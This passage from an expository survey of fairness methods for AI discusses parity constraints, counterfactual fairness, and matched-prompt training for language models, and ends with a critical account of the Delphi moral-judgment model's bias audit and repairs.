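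The condition matters because the language model may treat the groups unequally before training. Suppose that people in group 1 prefer response *a* to response *b* 80% of the time, while people in group 2 are evenly split. Before training, the model gives *a* to group 1 50% of the time and to group 2 80% of the time. If β, the weight on staying close to the original model, is 1, training with an ordinary reward quadruples the odds of *a* for group 1 and leaves them unchanged for group 2. Both groups then get *a* 80% of the time.

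Exact parity requires equal average agreement with the two groups. Agreement with group 2 averages 0.5 whatever the reward, so agreement with group 1 must also average 0.5, and the reward can no longer favor *a* for group 1. Training then leaves the language model unchanged, and the original gap of 30 points remains. Here the constrained reward produces a less equal language model than the unconstrained reward does.

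The main experiments don't test the theorem because they used the reward model only to choose among answers. Choi and colleagues did train Gemma with the parity-constrained reward at different values of β, and found the best balance of accuracy and fairness when β was between 0.03 and 0.1. Testing the theorem would also require training Gemma with an ordinary reward.

### Parity within levels of a permitted attribute

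FARO's third constraint is misleadingly named "counterfactual fairness". In the earlier draft, Choi and colleagues introduce it as "conditional fairness", citing Xu and colleagues, and then define it as "counterfactual fairness" with the same formula. Xu and colleagues present conditional fairness as an alternative to causal definitions because it doesn't require specifying how one attribute affects another.

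They illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall but the pattern changed within departments. In an invented example, one department admits 60% of applicants of either sex and another admits 20%. If three-quarters of men and one-quarter of women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. With department as the permitted attribute, the constraint is satisfied because men and women have equal admission rates within each department.

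Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man. She might have applied to the other department. Parity within departments doesn't test this, because it is judged by comparing women only with men who applied to the same department. The comparison is also between averages, so a department could reject mothers and still achieve parity by admitting more women without children.

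### Choosing the attributes

FARO's user has to supply S and U because the preference data don't identify them. Choi and colleagues suggest that an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to gender, but they also list age with race and sex as characteristics that society protects. Both treatments of age can be right, because whether to exclude it depends on the decision. American kidney allocation uses age to predict survival, while German law forbids self-driving cars from taking it into account.

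Xu and colleagues let decision-makers, or those who inspect their systems, choose which attributes are permitted. Ferrara and colleagues call the division between bias and quality a normative choice that should involve the people it affects. For a public body, legislators and regulators would normally make that choice, and a survey like the first stage of the kidney study could inform it. If an engineer takes S and U from whatever columns a dataset contains, the engineer makes that choice by default.

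The choice of permitted attributes, U, matters as much as the choice of protected attributes, S. If U is postcode, the constraint allows any gap between racial groups that arises because they live in different places. Permitting an attribute therefore also permits its use as a proxy for a protected one.

The user must also decide whether the finished model may use S as an input. FARO can train with group labels and then score responses without them, which makes it the kind of method that Lipton and colleagues criticized for relying on proxies. The model can instead take S as an input, but in many decisions about people that would be direct use of the forbidden feature. If nobody has recorded S, Choi and colleagues suggest inferring it from the prompt with a classifier or a language model. The constraint then equalizes results between the inferred groups.

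## Counterfactual fairness: from law school grades to language models

FARO's third constraint is named after a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under this definition, a decision about a person should be the same as it would have been if that person's excluded feature had been different.

A black applicant who had been white might also have gone to a different school and scored differently on a test. To work out such consequences, the designer needs a causal model, which has an equation for every measured fact that gives its value from its causes. Some causes are themselves measured. The rest are background variables, written U, which nothing measured affects. If A is the excluded feature, X the other facts about the person and Ŷ the model's output, Kusner and colleagues require that

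P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every alternative value a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the same person. The left side leaves the excluded feature as it is, and the right side switches it. Calculating the right side takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from the facts.
2. Change the excluded feature.
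3. Recompute everything downstream of it, keeping the background variables as inferred.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test score equals 36 plus the applicant's background, minus 6 if the applicant is black. A black applicant who scores 34 has a background of 34 − 30 = 4, and would have scored 40 if she were white. A white applicant who scores 38 has a background of 2. A school that ranks by test score prefers him, which is counterfactually unfair because her score depends on her race. If the school ranks by background instead, it prefers her, 4 to 2, and each applicant's background would be the same if their race were different.

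Fit-then-fix would still rank the white applicant first. It removes any weight placed directly on race, but it doesn't restore the six test points that the other applicant lost because of her race.

### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year from college grades and the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Their causal diagram has two sets of arrows:

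- race and sex → college grades, LSAT score, first-year grade
- knowledge → college grades, LSAT score, first-year grade

Knowledge is a background variable that nobody measured, and the model assumes it is independent of race and sex. The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only facts that the excluded features don't affect. None of the measured facts qualified here, so Kusner and colleagues built two models from unmeasured ones. The first estimates each student's knowledge. The second makes the stronger assumption that race and sex shift each score by a fixed amount, as in the example above, and uses what is left after removing that shift.

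| Model | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, additive | What race and sex leave unexplained in grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. But Kusner and colleagues believe that first-year grades are also biased by race and sex, so the full model is more accurate partly because it predicts that bias.

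They also checked the first two models by assuming the knowledge diagram was right and simulating each student with a different race or sex. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, though the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted diagram sex hardly affected the scores. The check measures how far a model departs from fairness if the diagram is right, but it doesn't test the diagram itself.

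Another of their examples shows that a fair model may need the excluded feature even when it scores people, whereas fit-then-fix needs it only for fitting. In this example, members of one race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. An insurer that knows a driver's race can subtract its effect on the choice of car, and what remains measures aggression. In a linear model, ordinary regression on race and car color does this automatically.

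### Kidneys and permitted paths

Applied strictly to age, the criterion removes much more information from kidney allocation than most people would want. Suppose a typical 30-year-old gains 20 years of life from a transplant and a typical 70-year-old gains 6. One candidate is 70 and healthy for her age, so she would gain 8 years. Another is 30 and in poor health, so he would gain 17. Because life expectancy depends on age, a counterfactually fair ranking can use only the difference between each candidate's gain and the typical gain at that age, which is +2 years for her and −3 for him. The ranking therefore gives her the kidney, even though he would gain nine more years of life from it.

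The usual solution is to permit some causal paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines a decision as fair if changing the excluded feature along only the unfair paths would not have changed the decision. For kidneys, a designer could permit the path from age through years gained to priority, and forbid any other path from age to priority. To test a ranking, the designer changes the 70-year-old's age, keeps her expected gain at 8 years, and checks that her priority stays the same. Under this rule the younger man gets the kidney, while two patients who would each gain 10 years tie, whatever their ages. The US kidney list makes a similar exception when it uses age to predict survival. If the designer permits no paths, the rule becomes the original criterion, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

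Kusner and colleagues describe a version of this themselves, using Berkeley's graduate admissions. They suggest that the university may use an applicant's choice of course if that choice is the applicant's own. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects would forbid using it. Under the original criterion, the invented case used to illustrate FARO is unfair, although women's lower overall admission rate in that case comes entirely from their choice of department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, counterfactual fairness requires equal overall admission rates if sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause.

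A permitted path can also carry something the designer wanted to exclude. If black patients die sooner after transplants because of worse follow-up care, a designer who permits the path from race through life expectancy lets that worse care count against them. The designer could permit the path from age through life expectancy and forbid the one from race, but would then have to estimate how long each black patient would live with the care that white patients get.

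Fair scores can predict outcomes poorly. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair prediction adjusts for the prejudice, but the business is still more likely to fail and leave its owner in debt. Silva, who was one of Kusner's co-authors, suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, ranking the rest by the fair score, and having governments or charities share the cost of failures. This can work for loans, but money can't replace the nine years lost in the kidney example.

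### A causal model that data cannot settle

Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind a counterfactual are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. In the test-score example, being black lowers everyone's score by six points. In a rival model, some black applicants would have scored 15 points more if they were white, and others would have scored less. Both models can predict the same scores for each group, and data can't distinguish them because nobody takes the test both as a black person and as a white one. But they imply different counterfactual scores for the applicant who scored 34, and therefore different conclusions about which decisions are fair to her.

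Designers usually settle the matter by assumption. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a program for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Each week, software gave each patient a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counselor, based partly on the pain the patient reported. Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so they could miss out on counselor calls even if the software was never given their ethnicity. The paper's method assumes that a patient at the 70th percentile of pain among Hispanic patients would have been at the 70th percentile among the others if he had not been Hispanic. This is less restrictive than a fixed deduction, but it still rules out any change in the patients' relative order.

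Kusner and colleagues respond by treating any causal model as provisional. If several are plausible, a designer can require approximate fairness under all of them at once. This protects against relying on one wrong model, though each added model tends to reduce the information the decision may use. Someone also has to decide which models are plausible. Álvarez (2026) observes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can judge the same criterion satisfied to different degrees.

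*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) raises a harder case, in which a disability halves the hours a student can work each day, and only exceptional students with that disability apply to law school. A causal model fitted to applicants would compare a typical disabled applicant with a typical applicant who has no disability, and would not account for what the disabled applicant overcame. Silva replies that a designer can build in the assumption that nobody would score worse without the disability. Under that assumption, a disabled applicant who has the same score as a non-disabled one would have scored at least as high if she had no disability, so a suitable fair predictor ranks her at least as high as the other applicant. The reply works, but the assumption comes from the designer's knowledge of disability, not from the applicants' records.

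### Whether race can be switched

Some critics object to the second step, changing the excluded feature. They follow the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation", which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces through the later literature. On this view, race has no well-defined effects because no experimenter can assign it. Kusner and colleagues think that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters already make one of these changes when they put different names on otherwise identical job applications.

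Other critics say that race can't be separated from the things it is supposed to cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the widely held view that race is socially constructed, and so tied to norms about appearance, wealth, location and education. If living in certain neighborhoods is part of what being black means in America, then a model can't recompute neighborhood as a separate effect of race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) uses the law school example to argue that a designer must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Silva dismisses the argument that race is too complex to be a cause as "an old favorite zombie".

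Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides of this dispute wrongly assume that a causal effect has to hold everything else equal. For example, a researcher studying how a prosecutor responds to arrest files can compare a black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The researcher can also compare a black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a white suspect arrested on the rich and largely white Upper East Side. Leavitt shows that both effects are well defined and that one randomized experiment can measure both. In data from an experiment on political candidates, Hispanic voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits were equal, but did prefer them when each candidate had traits typical of their own group.

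This removes one obstacle for counterfactual fairness, which also lets other facts change along with race. Part of the difficulty remains, because Leavitt compares one decision-maker's responses to two different people, while counterfactual fairness requires working out how a single person's life would have gone had they been of another race.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness needs much more knowledge than demographic parity, which requires only equal results on average. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the extra work achieves very little.

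They first prove that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy parity. If switching a person's group never changes the prediction, the prediction depends only on background. Background is distributed identically in every group, so the predictions are too. They then prove that any model that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair. They declare the model's output to be the person's background variable and predict that variable unchanged, so switching the group has no effect on the prediction.

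They also reran the law school example with a much simpler method. It measures how far each student's predicted grade is above or below the average for the student's own group, and converts that to the scale of the whole population:

new prediction = overall mean + overall SD × (old prediction − group mean) / group SD

Its error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model, and it needed no causal diagram. It also kept the order of students within each group, which Kusner and colleagues' models changed drastically. The additive model had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions clearly differed between groups.

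Silva rejects the second proof because it merely labels a model's output a background variable. A background variable is supposed to be a real cause that stays the same when the group changes. Suppose the simple method rates a black student one standard deviation above the average for black students. For her rating to be the same if she were white, she would also have to be one standard deviation above the average for white students. If students' standings in the actual and counterfactual worlds have a correlation of 0.5, her expected standing as a white student is only half a standard deviation above average, with a wide spread around it. No data can reveal that correlation, and Silva's point is that whether parity gives counterfactual fairness depends on the causal assumption. If the correlation is 1, as under a fixed deduction, the two coincide here.

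The first proof has limits too. If disability is the excluded feature and a model uses age, which disability doesn't affect, the model is counterfactually fair. But disabled people are older on average, so the model's average output for them differs from its average for other people, and parity fails. Versions of counterfactual fairness with permitted paths don't imply parity either. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under one causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people with the same hidden background. This resembles FARO's third constraint, except that FARO's user picks a recorded attribute, while here the causal model has to supply the hidden background.

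Silva is right about the logic. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves say that a model satisfying parity can fail counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, and that their result is for designers who may choose the causal model afterwards. A designer with that freedom can certify almost anything. But their practical criticism still applies where a designer assumes a fixed deduction anyway, because adjusting within groups then gives much the same protection for less effort. Their rerun also tests the additive model, which implies equal distributions of predictions across groups. Kusner and colleagues note that data can refute this, so the differences that Rosenblatt and Witter found are evidence that race and sex do not simply add a fixed amount to law students' scores.

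### Matched prompts for language models

A language model's designer has no causal diagram of everything a user might write. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kusner and colleagues' definition but replaces the causal calculation with matched pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. Researchers often use such pairs only to test finished models, but this team, mostly from Meta, also trained models on them.

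The prompts came from four public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about public figures. A language model, Kimi K2.5, created 1,636 pairs for race and 946 for sex, 2,582 in all. Another, GPT Sol 5.6, reviewed each pair and gave it one of three labels:

| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
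| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the correct answer differs | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

For invariant pairs, the answers may still differ in harmless ways, such as names and pronouns.

### How the reward model reacts to race and sex

Demir and colleagues first tested Skywork, the public reward model they planned to train with. They took answers that mentioned neither race nor sex and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. Since the answer stayed the same, any difference in score came from the prompt. Skywork scored the answer higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male prompt in 73.8%.

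These percentages combine two effects. One is a problem for ordinary training, and the other is that the reward model scored answers about 0.24 higher under the white or male prompt, whichever prompt they had been written for. Demir and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one prompt (16 here) and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. So a bonus that every answer to the prompt receives doesn't change which ones GRPO makes more likely.

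The other effect is a bonus for answers scored under the prompt they were written for. Answers written for white users scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, while answers written for black users scored only 0.153 higher under the white prompt. Half the gap between these figures, about 0.09, is the bonus for fitting the answer to the user's race. The bonus for sex is about 0.15. GRPO does respond to this bonus, because it affects some answers to a prompt more than others. If an answer that dwells on the user's race scores slightly better than one that simply answers the question, training makes the first kind more common, and the answers to the two prompts become less alike.

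### Four remedies

Demir and colleagues started every experiment from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, which they first trained on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on invariant pairs, once in the ordinary way and once with each of four remedies.

*Response matching* penalizes the model if, at any point in an answer, it assigns different probabilities to the next word under the two prompts. This also penalizes harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun.

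*Reward symmetrization* scores each answer twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other, and trains on the average. For the second score, a simple program swaps words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" in the answer, leaving phrases like "Black Friday" alone. Averaging lowers the reward for an answer that does well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalize the gap between the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

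*Reward expectation matching* penalizes a gap between the average rewards μ and μ′ of the answers to the two prompts:

½(μ − μ′)²

But μ and μ′ come from different prompts, whose reward scales can differ by any constant. Suppose the model answers black and white users equally well, but the answers average 5.00 under the black prompt and 5.24 under the white one because of Skywork's general preference. The remedy treats the 0.24 difference as unequal service, so it pushes the model toward worse answers for white users and better ones for black users.

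*Transformed reward expectation matching* removes this error by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. Write x and x′ for the two prompts, y and y′ for answers to them, r for the reward, E for the average and τ for the word-swapping program. The penalty is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

In the example, both sets of answers average 5.24 under the white prompt and 5.00 under the black one, so the gap between the sets is zero under each prompt and the model has nothing to correct. If the answers to black users really were worse, they would score lower than the other set under either prompt.

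### What training changed

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but less even-handed. The resulting model had the largest differences between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions where the right answer is to treat groups equally.

To assess free text, Demir and colleagues had three other language models rate each answer on four points: whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether it assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided comments on race or sex that nobody had asked for. Ordinary training had the lowest scores on all four. The remedies scored higher while achieving about the same reward on prompts that mention no one's race or sex, and transformed matching scored highest. Each remedy still left recognizable faults:

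| Remedy | Typical remaining faults |
|---|---|
| Response matching | Short demographic phrases, after which the two answers diverge |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or sex |
| Reward expectation matching | Talk of identity or diversity for one group, and different advice |
| Transformed matching | Mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments |

The human ratings are a weak point. Raters saw one answer at a time and had to imagine its counterpart. On invariant pairs, all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale. Agreement corrected for chance was only fair (0.26, where 1 is perfect). Averages over many pairs are more reliable than any single rating.

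Every remedy slowed the growth of the differences during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it or returned the model to its earlier even-handedness. With reward expectation matching, the final DiscrimEval gap was far above the starting model's. The starting model is a demanding standard only for even-handedness, since Demir and colleagues describe it as invariant but unhelpful.

The forced-choice tests also missed many of the problems. On BBQ, the stereotype questions used to test FARO, every trained model showed less bias than the starting model, including the one with ordinary training whose free text had become worse on all four points. Response matching did well on forced choices but much less well in free text. When asked about the role of a male change-management executive, a model trained this way described strategy, training and risk. For a female executive, it described a champion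 of gender inclusion and praised women's empathy. A white person who wanted to save money got general advice, while a black person with the same goal got advice built around black-led institutions, along with doubtful statistics about black savers. A penalty on each next word keeps a one-word answer stable, but small differences accumulate over several hundred words.

Some prompts call for different answers for different groups, so Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of invariant, dependent and neutral prompts, and applied the remedies only to the invariant ones. This preserved the quality of answers to dependent prompts, which ordinary training lowered. The separation was still imperfect. With transformed matching, the model got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the groups should be treated differently, and all the methods ended with the same DiscrimEval gap.

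### What a word swap leaves unchanged

Swapping "black" for "white" carries out the second of Kusner and colleagues' three steps and skips the other two. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) distinguishes changing a feature with all else equal from also changing whatever depends on it, and argues for the latter if race is a social construct that shapes the other facts. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compare the two on records about people. One version changes only the excluded feature, which they say ignores its effects on other facts. In the other version, a language model instructed to avoid stereotypes also rewrites any facts it predicts would have been different, so the result depends on what that model has learned about race.

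A model could give identical answers to prompts that say "I'm a black person" and "I'm a white person" and still give worse ones when a prompt contains a proxy for race, such as a largely black neighborhood or a name common among black Americans. Demir and colleagues' program doesn't change names or other implicit cues, and their pairs cover only two races and two sexes.

However, a full causal counterfactual would often be the wrong test for advice. Suppose a black user says she earns $30,000 and wants to save. If she had been white, she might have earned more, and good advice would then be different. An answer that ignored everything race affects would have to ignore her income. The word swap holds her income fixed, so in effect it permits every path from race to the answer except the explicit mention. This form of path-specific fairness has the advantage that nobody has to estimate how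 race affects income.

### Who labels the prompts

Here, whoever labels the pairs makes the choice that Kusner and colleagues leave to whoever draws the causal diagram. Demir and colleagues wrote the labeling guidelines with unnamed experts, and GPT Sol 5.6 applied them. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default. Labeling a pair dependent requires citing the specific content that should differ, and unclear cases are labeled agnostic. The researchers acknowledge that these judgments are contestable moral claims. They plan to release the pairs but not the scoring rubrics, because they don't want to present their judgments as the truth about which prompts should be invariant.

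The choice matters least for the agnostic pairs, where models trained with the remedies scored higher than ordinarily trained models whether the raters rewarded sameness or attention to the user's background. It matters more for pairs like the one about savings, which the guidelines treat as invariant, so a model loses points if it brings up programs for black savers after a user mentions being black. In the kidney survey, members of the public said which features should count, but nobody asked black users whether they would want to hear about these programs after mentioning their race.

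## Delphi: auditing a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments

Demir and colleagues decided in advance which prompts should get the same answer for everyone. Delphi's developers instead first trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from American crowdworkers, and then tested whether it had also learned the crowd's prejudices. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, opened Delphi to the public in October 2021, and users soon found racist and homophobic answers. Delphi is far behind today's language models, but its developers documented the full process of auditing a trained model, repairing it and auditing it again.

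### The training data

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of work they first released in 2021. They converted four existing datasets into one collection of questions and answers, the Commonsense Norm Bank:

| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations, with rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
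| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, labeled for offensive implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday cases |

Users could type in a situation and get a short verdict, or a statement and get a yes or no. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". The verdict was "it's okay" if the purpose was to save a child, but "it's wrong" if the purpose was to please a child.

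Crowdworkers rated 1,000 of Delphi's answers to new examples and accepted 92.8% of them, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. But if the raters shared a prejudice with the people who supplied the judgments, answers reflecting that prejudice would count as accurate on this test.

Only one of the four datasets, Social Bias Frames, was meant to counter prejudice, and it makes up less than 2% of the examples. Delphi was supposed to learn from it, for instance, that "saying that we should not lower our standards just to hire women" is "problematic".

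Delphi's prejudices may come both from crowdworkers and from the language model it was built on, which Google had trained on text from the web. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, so much of its ability to predict moral judgments probably came from that earlier training. Removing prejudiced judgments from the Norm Bank would not remove what the language model had already learned.

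### What users found

According to a report by The Verge, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, Delphi rated America "good" and Somalia "dangerous", and it approved of a white supremacist slogan. In a tool for comparing two statements, it also rated being straight "more morally acceptable" than being gay.

Futurism, whose report is also in the AI Incident Database, described Delphi's answers to two prompts that effectively differed only in a man's race. Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night", and Futurism called its answer about a black man "clearly racist".

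Delphi's answers were also lenient toward the rich. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, and rated it as unacceptable only at $15 billion. Within days of the launch, the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before asking a question. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that the institute also changed how it reviews systems before opening them to the public.

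The comparison tool also seems to have been switched off. This is an output filter in Goodin's sense. Users could no longer ask Delphi to rank gay and straight people, but this did not change what the model had learned.

### Testing human rights on 213 identities

Jiang and colleagues based their audit on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948:

1. They wrote 38 templates from the declaration, such as "X have the right to equal pay".
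2. They filled each template with 213 identities from 12 categories, such as "women" or "poor people". This gave 38 × 213 = 8,094 statements.
3. They recorded whether Delphi agreed with each statement. They assumed that everybody has every right, so any denial counted as a failure. Some templates describe violations, such as "X are held in slavery and servitude", and for those the expected answer is disagreement.
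4. They repeated the test with the word "should" added, as in "X should have the right to equal pay".

Delphi failed on 1.3% of the original statements, or about 105 of them. The failures were concentrated in a few categories:

| Category | Failure rate | Identities with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | Poor, homeless and lower-class people; also wealthy, rich and upper-class people |
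| Continent of origin | 2.96% | People from the Middle East, Africa, Central America and elsewhere |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | People from North Korea, Iran, China and elsewhere |
| Politics | 1.05% | Libertarians, Republicans |
| Nationality | 0.97% | Non-American, foreign, Cuban and American people |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | Black people, African Americans, Native Americans, Indigenous people |
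| Disability | 0.39% | Non-disabled people, able-bodied people, people of short stature |
| Religion | 0.22% | Protestants |
| Appearance | 0.20% | Beautiful people |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0% | None |

Some of the failures concern privileged groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention that someone is rich or able-bodied except to criticize privilege, so the model may have learned to associate those words with criticism.

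Adding "should" cut the failure rate to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. The drop also suggests that the first figure mixes moral disagreements with factual ones. "People from North Korea have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a description of North Korea, and someone who disagrees with the description may have no prejudice against North Koreans. The version with "should" is therefore the better test of prejudice. Delphi still disagreed with some of those statements, including ones about homeless people and people from North Korea.

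### How much a clean result proves

Delphi had no failures on sexual orientation in the audit, yet users had seen it rank being straight above being gay. The public version may have differed from the audited one, but the two results are compatible even if they were the same. A model can affirm every right of gay people in yes-or-no statements and still rank them below straight people when a user asks for a ranking. The 2025 paper covers only yes-or-no answers and short verdicts, so its audit could not have caught the rankings.

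The same goes for the man walking at night. Few people would openly deny the abstract principle that black men have a right to equal pay, but the question about the man on the street calls up a stereotype. An audit made up of rights statements tests whether the model repeats the principle. To test for the stereotype, an auditor would need matched pairs of concrete situations.

Adding one word removed about five-sixths of the failures, so another change in wording might well add some. The statements also name each identity outright, so they don't test for proxies.

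Each identity appears in only 38 statements of the first kind. If Delphi misjudged 7.6% of all possible statements about some group, it would still have about a 5% chance of judging 38 randomly chosen ones correctly, since 0.924^38 ≈ 0.05. These 38 were not chosen at random, and many have the same sentence structure, so a model that gets one right will probably get the others right.

The audit can establish that particular failures exist, such as the 6% rate for socioeconomic status. Press coverage had concentrated on race and sexuality, and an auditor who tested only those identities would have missed the category where Delphi did worst.

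### Two repairs

For the first repair, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that the public had typed into the website. These included about 16,000 on race, 13,000 on gender and 30,000 on other identities such as religion and nationality. One question was about black people walking towards you at night. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the corrected answers.

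| Wording | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| "have the right to" | 1.3% (about 105 failures) | 0.7% (about 57) |
| "should have the right to" | 0.2% (about 16) | 0.1% (about 8) |

The corrections came from users' questions rather than the audit's templates. The lower failure rates are therefore evidence that the repair carried over to statements it was not based on, although about half of the failures remained.

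Jiang and colleagues describe this repair as an approximation to a top-down rule because they chose questions where the Norm Bank had gaps. But they chose only the topics, and crowdworkers again supplied the answers. Where most crowdworkers share a prejudice, they will leave a prejudiced answer uncorrected. The crowdworkers also saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

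The selection of questions also limits the repair. The team found questions about race and gender by searching for keywords, which would miss a question about a man with a typically black name. The repair also depends on what users thought to ask, since it was built from their questions, and many were trying to provoke the kind of answer they had read about.

The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, added explicit rules. For each situation, the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the original wording, on paraphrases and on parts of the sentence. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles of Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions among the verdicts, keeps the largest weighted set with the fewest contradictions, and takes a majority vote. In one example, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but two paraphrases of it as negative, and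 the combined system rated it as negative.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public website, and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. These tests don't isolate questions about identity, so they don't show how well the system would exclude race. The design also isn't suited to a strict ban on counting race, which would need a rule that always overrides the crowd's judgment. Delphi's verdict on the full situation, which is learned from the crowd, has a weight of 3 and each rule has a weight of 1, so the verdict can override a rule.

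Delphi-Hybrid lets an auditor see which verdicts went into an answer and which ones the system discarded, whereas Delphi alone shows only the answer.

### Prejudice in the form of a verdict

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project. They argued that a system that averages a crowd's judgments and returns "it's wrong" presents the crowd's existing prejudices as a moral verdict. They considered Delphi an inconsistent model of normative ethics, meaning what people ought to do, although its makers presented it as a description of what people think.

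They also criticized where the judgments came from. Three of the datasets behind Delphi took all or much of their material from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One of the three, Social Chemistry, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the Norm Bank.

Fraser and colleagues provided some evidence for this criticism in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). They gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers tended to reflect the moral principles of its annotators' demographic groups. The "average" is therefore that of a particular crowd, which Jiang and colleagues describe as mainly educated, white and American. Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi treats eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

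Delphi's makers conceded much of this from the start. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* quotes them as saying that Delphi "likely reflects" the views of majority groups in the United States, such as white, heterosexual and able-bodied people. In the 2025 paper they add that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from a crowd by arguing that researchers who write moral rules themselves have to rely much more on their own values. They also answer the argument that morality is too personal to teach to a machine by citing evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that societies agree on a good deal of it.

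The last reply doesn't answer the objection about prejudice, because a prejudice can be widely shared. The claim to be merely describing people's views is also hard to reconcile with the audit. If most crowdworkers would deny homeless people some right, a model built only to predict their judgments should give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues count that answer as a failure, so they hold Delphi to a standard that doesn't come from the crowd.

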